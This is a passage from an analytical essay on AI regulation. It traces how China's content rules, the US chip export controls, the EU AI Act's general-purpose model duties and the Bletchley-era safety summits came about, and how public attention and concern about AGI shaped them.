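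So powerful people were paying close attention, but their concern was information control. Xi Jinping and other top leaders set the general direction and do not seem to have worked on the rules directly. Mid-level officials at the CAC were the main advocates for the rules, with help from academics, engineers and company researchers. By December 2020 they had got recommendation algorithms and deepfakes onto the Party's list of subjects for new laws over the next five years.

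The public was also paying attention when officials made these rules. In February 2019 a user known as "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from an old television series. The clip went viral, and within two months a legislative committee had proposed a ban on faking people's likenesses. A face-swapping app called Zao caused another outcry that August, and a first, rather vague rule on labelling fake video followed in November.

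The clause on workers has the clearest origin. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of two food-delivery companies set such tight deadlines that riders ran red lights, and some died. The article spread widely, and the draft rules of August 2021 included protection for such workers. Advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the article and the outcry over it were the reason. This is unusually strong evidence of public influence, because the clause had little to do with the CAC's usual work and people close to the drafting explained why it was there.

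Sheehan says the CAC is unusually responsive to public outcry because its job includes monitoring and censoring what people say online. But the state didn't welcome all public pressure, and police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes while officials were writing protections for riders.

Companies also had some influence, though not always the kind they wanted. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unfair name for a useful technology and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC adopted the term but gave it a much broader definition, covering generated text and image enhancement as well as face swaps, so Tencent may have helped bring more of its own products under the rules.

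### What ChatGPT changed in China

The deep synthesis provisions held up better after ChatGPT's release than Neuillé (2025) suggests in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, which treats them as a case of rapid obsolescence because ChatGPT made even their terminology look dated within days. The provisions already covered tools that generate text, as Sheehan notes, and their registration duties still applied under the rules that came next. But the drafters had not foreseen how capable or popular chatbots would become, and regulators soon decided they needed more specific rules.

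More than four years passed between the attacks on Toutiao in *People's Daily* and the signing of the first rules. The CAC and other agencies issued the interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's release, and the measures came into force on 15 August.

The final text is softer than the CAC's April draft. The draft required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, while the final measures require them to take effective steps to improve the data. The final measures also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content. They exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, which excludes a good deal of research. Sheehan writes that technological and economic changes during those months changed how the state weighed political security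 against AI development, and this is probably why the text became milder. If so, the surge of attention brought in people who wanted Chinese companies to catch up as well as people who wanted control.

Enforcement, though, became stricter. The registry had begun as a place to file basic information, but regulators started to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, so it worked much more like a licence. In October 2023 a Chinese standards body proposed tests for models to pass before registration. Objectionable material would have to make up less than 4 per cent of each training dataset, and a model would have to give acceptable answers to more than 90 per cent of prompts on sensitive subjects, including ideology, politics, race and gender. ChatGPT had made Chinese officials move faster and check more, but they still mostly checked what the models said.

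### The chip controls of 7 October 2022

The American rules concerned hardware. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design most of the best ones or make machines needed to produce them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the announcement from the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, the new controls restricted:

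- sales to China of advanced computing chips and computers containing them;
- items destined for Chinese supercomputers;
- chipmaking equipment, and other items for Chinese factories producing logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips past set thresholds;
- work by Americans that helps such factories;
- certain goods made in other countries with American technology.

Companies could apply for a licence, but the Bureau would apply a "presumption of denial" to most chip sales and to Chinese-owned factories. The controls ended sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, its best AI chips at the time. They took effect in stages over two weeks, and the Bureau invited public comments only after issuing them.

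The US government gave military and humanitarian reasons for its chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) names AI as one of the uses of advanced computing. The concerns it lists include faster military planning, autonomous weapons systems, nuclear weapon and missile design, and surveillance of Chinese citizens. It also cites China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its stated reasons do not include AGI or the danger of losing control of an AI system. When the government tightened the controls in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, the Bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) still justified them by Chinese "military modernization".

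The idea for the chip controls came from a small group, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and at an AI commission set up by Congress had recommended controls on chips and chipmaking tools. Work on the equipment controls began before Biden's inauguration, and several of the analysts joined his administration in 2021. Biden approved the plan by early 2022.

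In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China fired missiles into the sea around the island. One former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" and made the need for speed clearer, though the controls were not a response to it. The H100's approaching launch added a deadline. Kingdon's theory fits this well, because the proposal was finished months before the visit and China's response, which helped get it adopted but had nothing to do with AI.

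### Was AGI on anyone's mind in Washington?

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the best public account of the administration's thinking in a speech three weeks before the chip controls (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in some technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He mentioned AI as one of several computing technologies, alongside quantum systems, and computing was one of three priorities, with biotechnology and clean energy. Nothing in the speech suggested that he thought AI might soon match people at most work.

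Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau at the time, describes the aim similarly. In The Wire China's 2026 interview *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he says the aim was to slow China's development of military AI, and he compares access to the best chips with having better radar. He also sees continuity with Trump's first term, when officials worked to stop sales of the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines to China. In 2020 that administration had already used the rule on foreign-made goods against the Chinese company Huawei. Officials had therefore developed much of the approach for other purposes.

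Some evidence does link the chip controls to concern about AGI. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Sullivan organised a planning exercise in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might go, including the possibility that AGI would arrive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that concern about AGI partly drove the controls, citing people such as Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford before leading CSET and then working in the White House. But a person's background only shows what they probably knew about, which doesn't explain why a president signed something. The same article also dates the sharp rise in officials' concern about AGI to after ChatGPT.

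Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, takes a position between these two. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* quotes Miller as saying that "the real cause" of the controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. This seems the most likely reading. Officials took AI very seriously and understood that computing power mattered to it, which many politicians in 2022 did not. They could believe both without expecting AGI.

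Later writers often describe the chip controls as part of a race to AGI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* presents them as half of a strategy to hold China back while the United States moves towards AGI, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links them to fear of China getting there first. AGI had become a common subject in Washington by then, so these accounts are better evidence of how people came to see the policy than of why it began. Sullivan's own language changed too. Three days before leaving office in January 2025, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe.

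Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's 2025 AI plan, doubts even the military explanation and thinks the controls were about economic competition. He did not help design them, but if he is right, AGI was still not the reason for them.

### Quiet rules that business did not like

The chip controls fit poorly with Culpepper's account of quiet politics, in which business usually gets its way on issues that voters ignore. Few voters were following chip policy, yet the rule surprised Nvidia and hurt it. China's share of the company's revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024, though Nvidia's sales there still grew.

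The administration had brought in its own experts, so companies lacked their usual advantage in expertise. The Bureau already had the legal power to act without a vote in Congress. Calling the controls a national security matter gave their designers a reason to overrule commercial objections. In 2023 the Commerce Department wanted to let Nvidia sell China a chip comparable to one the department was about to ban, and the other agencies and the White House refused. American equipment makers did somewhat better by cooperating up to a point and persuading many officials that narrow rules would be enough.

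Business influence returned later, and much more openly. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it had rescinded a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that Biden had introduced in his last days in office, though Estevez says it only stopped enforcing the rule, which remains on the books. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, appealed directly to Trump, and in August the government reversed a ban on selling a weaker chip, the H20, to China in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. It has since allowed sales of the H200, which Estevez calls several times better than the limit his Bureau had set. By September 2025 the Bureau had lost at least 30 per cent of its export policy and licensing staff.

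The controls have partly lasted. Estevez thinks China still cannot make comparable chips, partly because of the limits on equipment. But the loosening suggests that beliefs about AGI may matter more for keeping such a rule than they did for making it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and anyone who agrees has less reason to give up chip sales to delay China by a year or two. Trade bargaining also matters, and Trump might have traded the controls away whatever his advisers believed about AGI.

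### Rules with another purpose

Defenders of the awareness claim can reply that China wanted to control information and calm public anger, the United States wanted a military lead, and neither was trying to make frontier AI safe. On this view, the cases provide no evidence about whether a government would restrain its own leading companies without understanding the stakes of AGI.

The reply is right about the purposes of both sets of rules. The chip controls placed no limit on what an American company could train or release. The danger they describe is a stronger Chinese military, not a model that people can't control. They also mention weapons capable of mass killing, so a quick text search might class them as rules against catastrophe. China's content rules did bind Chinese companies, but a model could pass every test on political content and still help someone make a weapon.

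But anyone who makes this reply gives up the broad claim that no binding AI rule appears without awareness of AGI stakes. The Chinese rules are a clear counterexample, and the chip controls are probably another. Both still had some elite attention, since a few well-placed officials worked on each for years.

The chip controls also weaken the narrower claim about catastrophic risk, which rests on the sacrifices needed to restrain advanced AI. Washington accepted lost sales for one of the country's most valuable companies, and months of friction with the Dutch and Japanese governments, because of fairly ordinary military rivalry. Those sacrifices were easier to accept because the controls restrained a rival, whereas a safety rule for American developers would have to overcome that rivalry.

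Both governments also gained powers they could use for purposes the rules' authors had not planned. A Chinese regulator that can hold back a chatbot for its political answers could in principle hold one back for dangerous answers, and in 2026 the American government issued an export-control order on AI models themselves.

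## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union had been working on its AI Act for nineteen months when OpenAI released ChatGPT. China's content rules and the American chip controls were already finished, so they show what governments did without the surge of attention that followed the release. The AI Act has dated drafts from before and after it, so it is a much better case for seeing what the surge changed.

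Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected European Parliament each adopt a position on it. Negotiators from all three then settle the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Member states take turns holding the Council's presidency for six months, and the country holding it drafts the Council's compromise texts. A "French text" is therefore one that France drafted during its presidency, and it may differ from what the French government wanted.

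### From no duties to postponed duties

In April 2021, the Commission proposed regulating AI by how people use it. Software that screens job applicants could face strict duties, while a spam filter would not (Uuk 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to count as high-risk.

Under the proposal, a company that only supplied the underlying model had almost no obligations. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal negotiators reached in December 2023, the proposal mentioned suppliers of "pre-trained models" only to say that they "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies building and using the final product.

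Models without a fixed purpose already existed. OpenAI had released GPT-3, one of the best language models of its time, in June 2020. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, blame the omission on path dependence. The Commission kept the approach of its February 2020 white paper, which reflected earlier scandals over statistical tools such as COMPAS, a program American courts used to predict reoffending. Such a tool has one purpose, so a regulator can assess how risky that purpose is.

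Critics noticed the gap within months. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from advanced technology, says the institute and others raised it in a public consultation in August 2021. Uuk helped shape the later rules and has an interest in showing that people saw the problem early, but the law firm Taylor Wessing also dates the first calls for regulation to that month. Some critics had concerns other than AGI. Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* calls the omission a major loophole and mentions biased output and disinformation.

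The first official response was to exempt these systems explicitly. On 30 November 2021, exactly a year before ChatGPT's release, the Slovenian presidency presented a new Article 52a. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying explanation that supplying a general-purpose system "should not, as such, trigger any" of the Act's requirements. The duties would fall on whoever sold or used the system under their own name for a purpose that the Act covered. Uuk fairly describes this text as the earliest hint that such systems needed separate treatment, but it would have placed no duties on their developers.

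France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the exemption. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), dated 13 May, contains the new articles. If a general-purpose system might serve as a high-risk system, or as part of one, its developer would have had to:

- manage its risks and meet the Act's standards for data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
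- write technical documentation and keep it available to authorities for ten years;
- check its own compliance before putting the system on the market and monitor it afterwards;
- give companies building high-risk products the information they needed to comply.

Nearly any general-purpose system *might* serve a high-risk use, so this covered a great deal, including open-source software and models that a customer would train further. But the French text exempted small and medium-sized companies, however capable their models. It also exempted any other developer that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided the developer did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. A developer that later learned of a significant pattern of misuse had to act on it.

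The stated purpose was a "fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model can't easily check how that model was trained, so it makes sense to give the model's developer some of the responsibility, whether or not AGI is a concern.

National officials discussed the French text on 17 May, and industry associations soon campaigned against it. That September, BSA (2022), which represents software companies, led ten associations in urging the EU to reject any rules for general-purpose AI. They warned of "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and of harm to open-source development. Before the Council's vote, BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, objected that Europe would lose access to some systems and called for an impact assessment.

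The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but it was not responding to the chatbot. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the note that sent the text to ministers, records that the member states' ambassadors had unanimously agreed it on 18 November and passed it on without changes.

By then the text was weaker than the French version. Some of the high-risk requirements would still apply to general-purpose systems, but only after a second legal act (an implementing act) had specified how. (Taylor Wessing writes that this version imposed *all* the high-risk obligations, but the Council's note refers to "certain requirements".) The Commission would first have to consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment, and member states would keep the final say. Developers could still avoid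 the requirements by excluding high-risk uses. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains the postponement as a way to avoid a clash between governments whose views were diverging.

Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict roughly this outcome. Few voters had heard of general-purpose AI, and companies got a delay, an impact assessment and an exit, although they had wanted the rules removed. The timing alone can't show whether lobbying or disagreement between governments mattered more.

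### Parliament regulates the model itself

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. Parliament was able to respond before the Council because it had been slower and was still preparing its position.

The position that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 introduced the term "foundation model" and set duties for developers of all such models, whatever their use. Developers would have had to identify how a model might harm people's health, safety or basic rights, the environment, democracy or the rule of law, and then reduce those risks. They would have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they couldn't remove. Developers of models that generate content would also have had to disclose that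 AI had made it, design the model not to produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

According to a Council of the EU comparison, the Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk products and let the Commission work out the details, whereas Parliament wrote requirements for the models directly into the law. Under Parliament's version, a company could no longer avoid its duties by adding a sentence to the instructions.

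Some of the pressure for stricter rules came from researchers who cared more about present harms than about AGI. AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* describes a brief written by academics and campaigners, with more than 50 other signatories. They wanted the law to cover more than chatbots, and they recommended the definition in the Council's position as a good model. Officials had written that definition before ChatGPT's release, but these critics were still able to use it afterwards.

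Business groups kept making much the same case. In March 2023 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked the EU to go back to regulating particular uses, and warned that Europeans might otherwise lose access to low-risk systems. On 29 September around 15 associations, including BSA, wrote to the negotiators. DOT Europe's *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) repeats the phrase "risk-based approach" from the letter of a year before. But the fallback position had changed. According to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023), the associations now wanted developers to be able to prohibit high-risk uses. The French text had offered this way to avoid the rules when BSA and its allies were asking the EU to reject general-purpose rules outright.

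### November 2023

On 24 October 2023 the negotiators seemed close to a compromise. Parliament was ready to give up equal duties for all foundation models in return for stricter duties on the most powerful ones. A Spanish presidency draft of 5 November would have required all developers to document their models and show that they respected copyright. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits.

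Four days later the talks broke down. Taylor Wessing reports that several governments, especially those of France, Germany and Italy, opposed any plan to regulate foundation models, and that Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The three governments wanted a code of conduct under which companies would regulate themselves. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had put pressure on them, fearing that they would fall further behind American and Chinese competitors. Aleph Alpha had recently secured funding commitments of about 500 million dollars.

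France had therefore gone from drafting duties for model developers to opposing them in eighteen months. This was partly because a country holding the Council presidency is supposed to broker a deal rather than push its own line, and partly because France now had a new company to protect, Mistral, founded only that spring. The excitement that made foundation models a public issue also brought investors and national champions into the argument. This fits Schattschneider's warning that nobody can choose who joins a widening fight, because the rules came closest to disappearing a year after ChatGPT's release, when attention was far higher than when the Council had quietly agreed to them.

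The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November. It kept two tiers but required less of developers, who would publish "model cards" describing how their models worked. Those whose models posed a systemic risk would face extra monitoring, and the Commission would draw up non-binding codes of practice. The text did not mention penalties. Negotiators took it as their new starting point two days later.

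Time pressure probably saved the rules. The last planned trilogue was on 6 December, Spain's presidency was about to end, and Parliament faced elections in June 2024. Parliament wanted much stricter duties than the three governments did, and if neither side gave way, the EU could lose a law with which it hoped to lead the world. A separate bill on foundation models would not have put the same pressure on both sides to compromise.

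### The December deal

The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December after a session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues. The negotiators called the models "general-purpose AI models" and divided the duties into two tiers.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. If a model carries "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, including by testing it as an attacker would. The developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

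The Act has lighter rules for openly released models. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from the final talks, would have exempted them from all but a few obligations if the developer published the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. Under the final law, their developers need to provide only the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the models carry systemic risk. This helped Mistral, which had released the weights of its first model.

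That line depends mainly on how much computation went into training. The law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. To estimate the total, a developer multiplies the number of operations its chips perform each second by the number of seconds they run. For example, 10,000 chips each performing 400 trillion operations a second would together perform 4 × 10^18 a second and cross the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

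Negotiators had considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the idea of measuring computation to the Center for AI Governance, and notes that a prominent paper of July 2023 gave 10^26 as an example of a level at which a model might become dangerous. The analysis also predicts that the threshold will become less useful as developers train smaller models on more and better data and get stronger results from less computation. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model on other grounds, such as test results or number of users. A developer can contest the designation by showing that its model doesn't pose systemic risks.

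The definition of systemic risk is less clear than the threshold. It covers harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but only if the harm can spread at scale and the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* asks whether a harm that smaller models also cause would fall outside the definition even after becoming widespread.

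Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and it entered into force on 1 August. One of its explanatory recitals lists the dangers that developers should consider, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems of control when a model doesn't follow human intent. So the general-purpose chapter counts as a rule aimed at catastrophic risk, unlike the French text, which was concerned with sharing the work fairly.

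### What did the surge change?

The French presidency had written detailed duties for developers of general-purpose AI six months before ChatGPT's release, and the Council's compromise was complete twelve days before the release. These drafts contradict the popular account, given by Boine and Rolnick, that policymakers discovered the gap after the release and decided late in the process to add provisions on general-purpose AI.

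It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that, without ChatGPT, the implementing act might have required very little or never have appeared. The Council had postponed the duties and left the final decision to member states that already disagreed, and three of the largest later opposed binding rules altogether. But without ChatGPT, Mistral and Aleph Alpha might also have had less money and less influence over their governments. The drafts cannot show which effect would have been larger.

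Others say that the surge strengthened rules already in progress. Uuk comes close to this view, arguing that ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore". Comparing the main provisions gives more mixed evidence.

| Provision | French text, May 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A possible high-risk use | Being a foundation model | Being a general-purpose model |
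| Technical documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing risks | Yes | Yes | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Summary of training content | No | Copyrighted data in generative models | Yes |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | No | No | Yes |
| Exit by excluding high-risk uses | Yes | No | No |

The final law is in some ways milder than the French text for models below the systemic-risk threshold. Their developers don't have to run a risk management process or meet a cybersecurity standard, although they can't use their instructions to avoid the remaining duties. The final law is clearly stricter than the Council's position for the most capable models.

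The drafts best fit the view that the law's target changed from uses to models. In every version before ChatGPT, a developer's duties depended on whether someone might use its system for something high-risk. From June 2023 they depended on what the model was, and from December also on how capable it was. The French text had already moved partly in this direction by covering the original developer, so the surge changed the reason for regulating developers but didn't introduce the idea.

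Even this change had more than one cause. In 2023, some of the researchers behind the advances in AI were publicly warning about its dangers, and work on dangerous capabilities gave negotiators a way to measure which models to worry about. The systemic-risk tier owes more to that specialist attention than to the millions of people trying out a chatbot, most of whom probably knew nothing about how computation is measured. The copyright provisions address a separate complaint about developers' use of other people's work. Public excitement helped both groups get heard, but it doesn't explain why one chapter contains both a computation threshold and a copyright policy.

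The Act's drafting history partly supports the claim that binding rules depend on awareness. Lawmakers were already drafting legal duties for model developers with little public attention and no stated concern about AGI. They added duties aimed at catastrophic risk only after such concern had reached them. This fits the narrower claim that rules on catastrophic risk need awareness of the stakes, but one sequence of drafts can't prove that the awareness was necessary.

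### A voluntary code backed by law

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice that developers can follow to demonstrate compliance until formal technical standards exist. The Commission's new AI Office oversaw the drafting, and nearly a thousand stakeholders took part. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, and the duties began to apply on 2 August.

The code helps companies comply with binding duties, whereas France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code to replace such duties. By July 2026 more than twenty companies had signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so xAI must prove in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. The safety commitments were apparently not the hardest part for xAI to accept.

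The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

According to Uuk, the AI Office had more than 125 staff in July 2026 and expected to grow to at least 140. Its AI safety unit works on the systemic risks of the most capable models. A panel of 60 independent experts, who are not allowed to have ties to AI developers, advises the Office and can alert it to new dangers. Downs expected agencies set up near a peak of alarm to outlast the public's interest, and the AI Office is a good candidate to do so.

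### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* attributes the proposal to complaints from industry and member states that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The proposal became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

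| Part of the AI Act | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit assessment | Delayed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Moved largely to the EU's separate law on machinery |
| Training staff to understand AI | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
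| Marking AI-generated content | Systems already on the market get until 2 December 2026 |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | New ban on AI systems that produce them, from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Unchanged |

Legislators postponed the duties on high-risk uses, which the Commission had considered most important in 2021. They didn't change the articles that define systemic risk and set out model developers' duties, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a general pause. The only edit to the general-purpose chapter removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. According to the Omnibus's recitals, codes have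 limited legal effect and don't create a presumption of compliance.

The same law gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms. When supervising these systems, the Office can enter business premises, order access to the systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover. Governments limited these powers somewhat. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, an early draft required the Office to open proceedings when it had reasonable suspicions, and a later one only allowed it to. The final law also makes opening proceedings optional.

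The general-purpose rules survived the first major revision of the Act, which kept their original timetable and somewhat strengthened their enforcer. Continued alarm about AGI is one possible reason, but there are simpler ones. The general-purpose duties already applied and companies had a finished code to follow, whereas the high-risk rules still lacked standards and national authorities to enforce them. The general-purpose rules also fall on a small number of mostly foreign developers, while the high-risk rules affect employers, banks and manufacturers across Europe, so member states have more reason to ask for relief from the high-risk rules.

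Even if the Act remains law, it may not be strictly enforced. The Commission has to decide how closely to examine a model, whether a developer's safety measures are good enough, and when to risk a dispute over withdrawing a popular product. Uuk, who is generally optimistic about the Act, thinks its success will depend on the political will to make such decisions.

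## The Bletchley summit and the summits that followed

In 2023, while the EU was debating duties for model developers, the British government went from calling such duties premature to hosting the first international summit on the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at the time). Few leaders took those dangers as seriously that year as the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Three years later, Britain still has no law on frontier models, so the episode is a good test of whether a leader's alarm is enough to produce binding rules.

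### From a light touch to a summit

Before ChatGPT, British AI policy had little to do with AGI. As Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane". Years before the alarm that led to the Bletchley summit, the committee also proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI, to be held by the end of 2019.

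The white paper of March 2023 continued this policy. Existing regulators would supervise how people used AI rather than the technology itself. Ministers acknowledged that foundation models might change matters but thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action". Sunak's government also announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, mainly to give Britain capable models of its own and get people to adopt them.

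That same month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the British entrepreneur Ian Hogarth signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and they also met Sunak in May.

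Accounts of the meeting differ on whose idea the summit was. Ritchie and colleagues write that the executives argued for Britain to lead one. In a TIME report carried by Magzter, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed such a worrying statement, then invited them to a summit his government was already planning. He had probably seen the statement before its release if the meeting was in May. If the companies did suggest the summit, they helped choose the forum.

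Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June, when policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). He also refocused the taskforce on safety and put Hogarth in charge.

In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. Cheung analyses the role of ideas in policy, examining how talk of "existential threats" after the release of the new models affected plans already under way. In Cheung's view, the power to set the digital agenda is becoming a distinct form of power.

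The dates fit Cheung's finding, since the summit was announced only about three months after the white paper. But company executives were lobbying in the same weeks, and the effect of the framing is hard to separate from the influence of the people who promoted it. The change was also limited, affecting what Britain funded and what it did abroad much more than what it required of companies.

By October, Sunak was urging other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). In a speech on 26 October he said that companies shouldn't be left "marking their own homework". But he also more or less ruled out new law before the delegates arrived, saying that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because it was hard to write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood.

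### What the delegates agreed

About 150 people met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned problems of control when AI does not follow human intent. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "artificial general intelligence".

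The declaration creates no legal duties and contains no deadlines, inspections or penalties. Its signatories "affirm", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve". They accepted that countries' approaches might differ with their circumstances and laws. They also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans.

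The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that some of the countries and the leading developers agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before release. Governments would build the capacity to do so "depending on their circumstances", and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do this testing. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that details of this early access were scarce. The chair's summary sets no penalty for a company that refuses a test. It also reports that Britain commissioned the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science, with advisers from the participating countries.

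Several delegates said that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". Others suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, or should test models early in their training. The chair's summary leaves these proposals to later summits. Britain had planned to propose a register of frontier models, according to sources quoted in AIPressRoom's *Britain’s Big AI Summit Is a Doom-Obsessed Mess*, but the declaration doesn't contain one.

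Verdicts on the Bletchley summit depended on what people had hoped for. *Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals for reducing extinction risk, had said in advance that an "adequate" summit would acknowledge that frontier AI could cause human extinction and agree in principle to limit the scaling-up of models. The summit did neither. Hawes and Hall (2023), in *After the Summit*, thought it had gone better than many people expected, given how quickly Britain organised it and how awkward the guest list was. It was impressive as diplomacy, particularly because some Conservatives had opposed inviting China.

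### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its main product was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework stating what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

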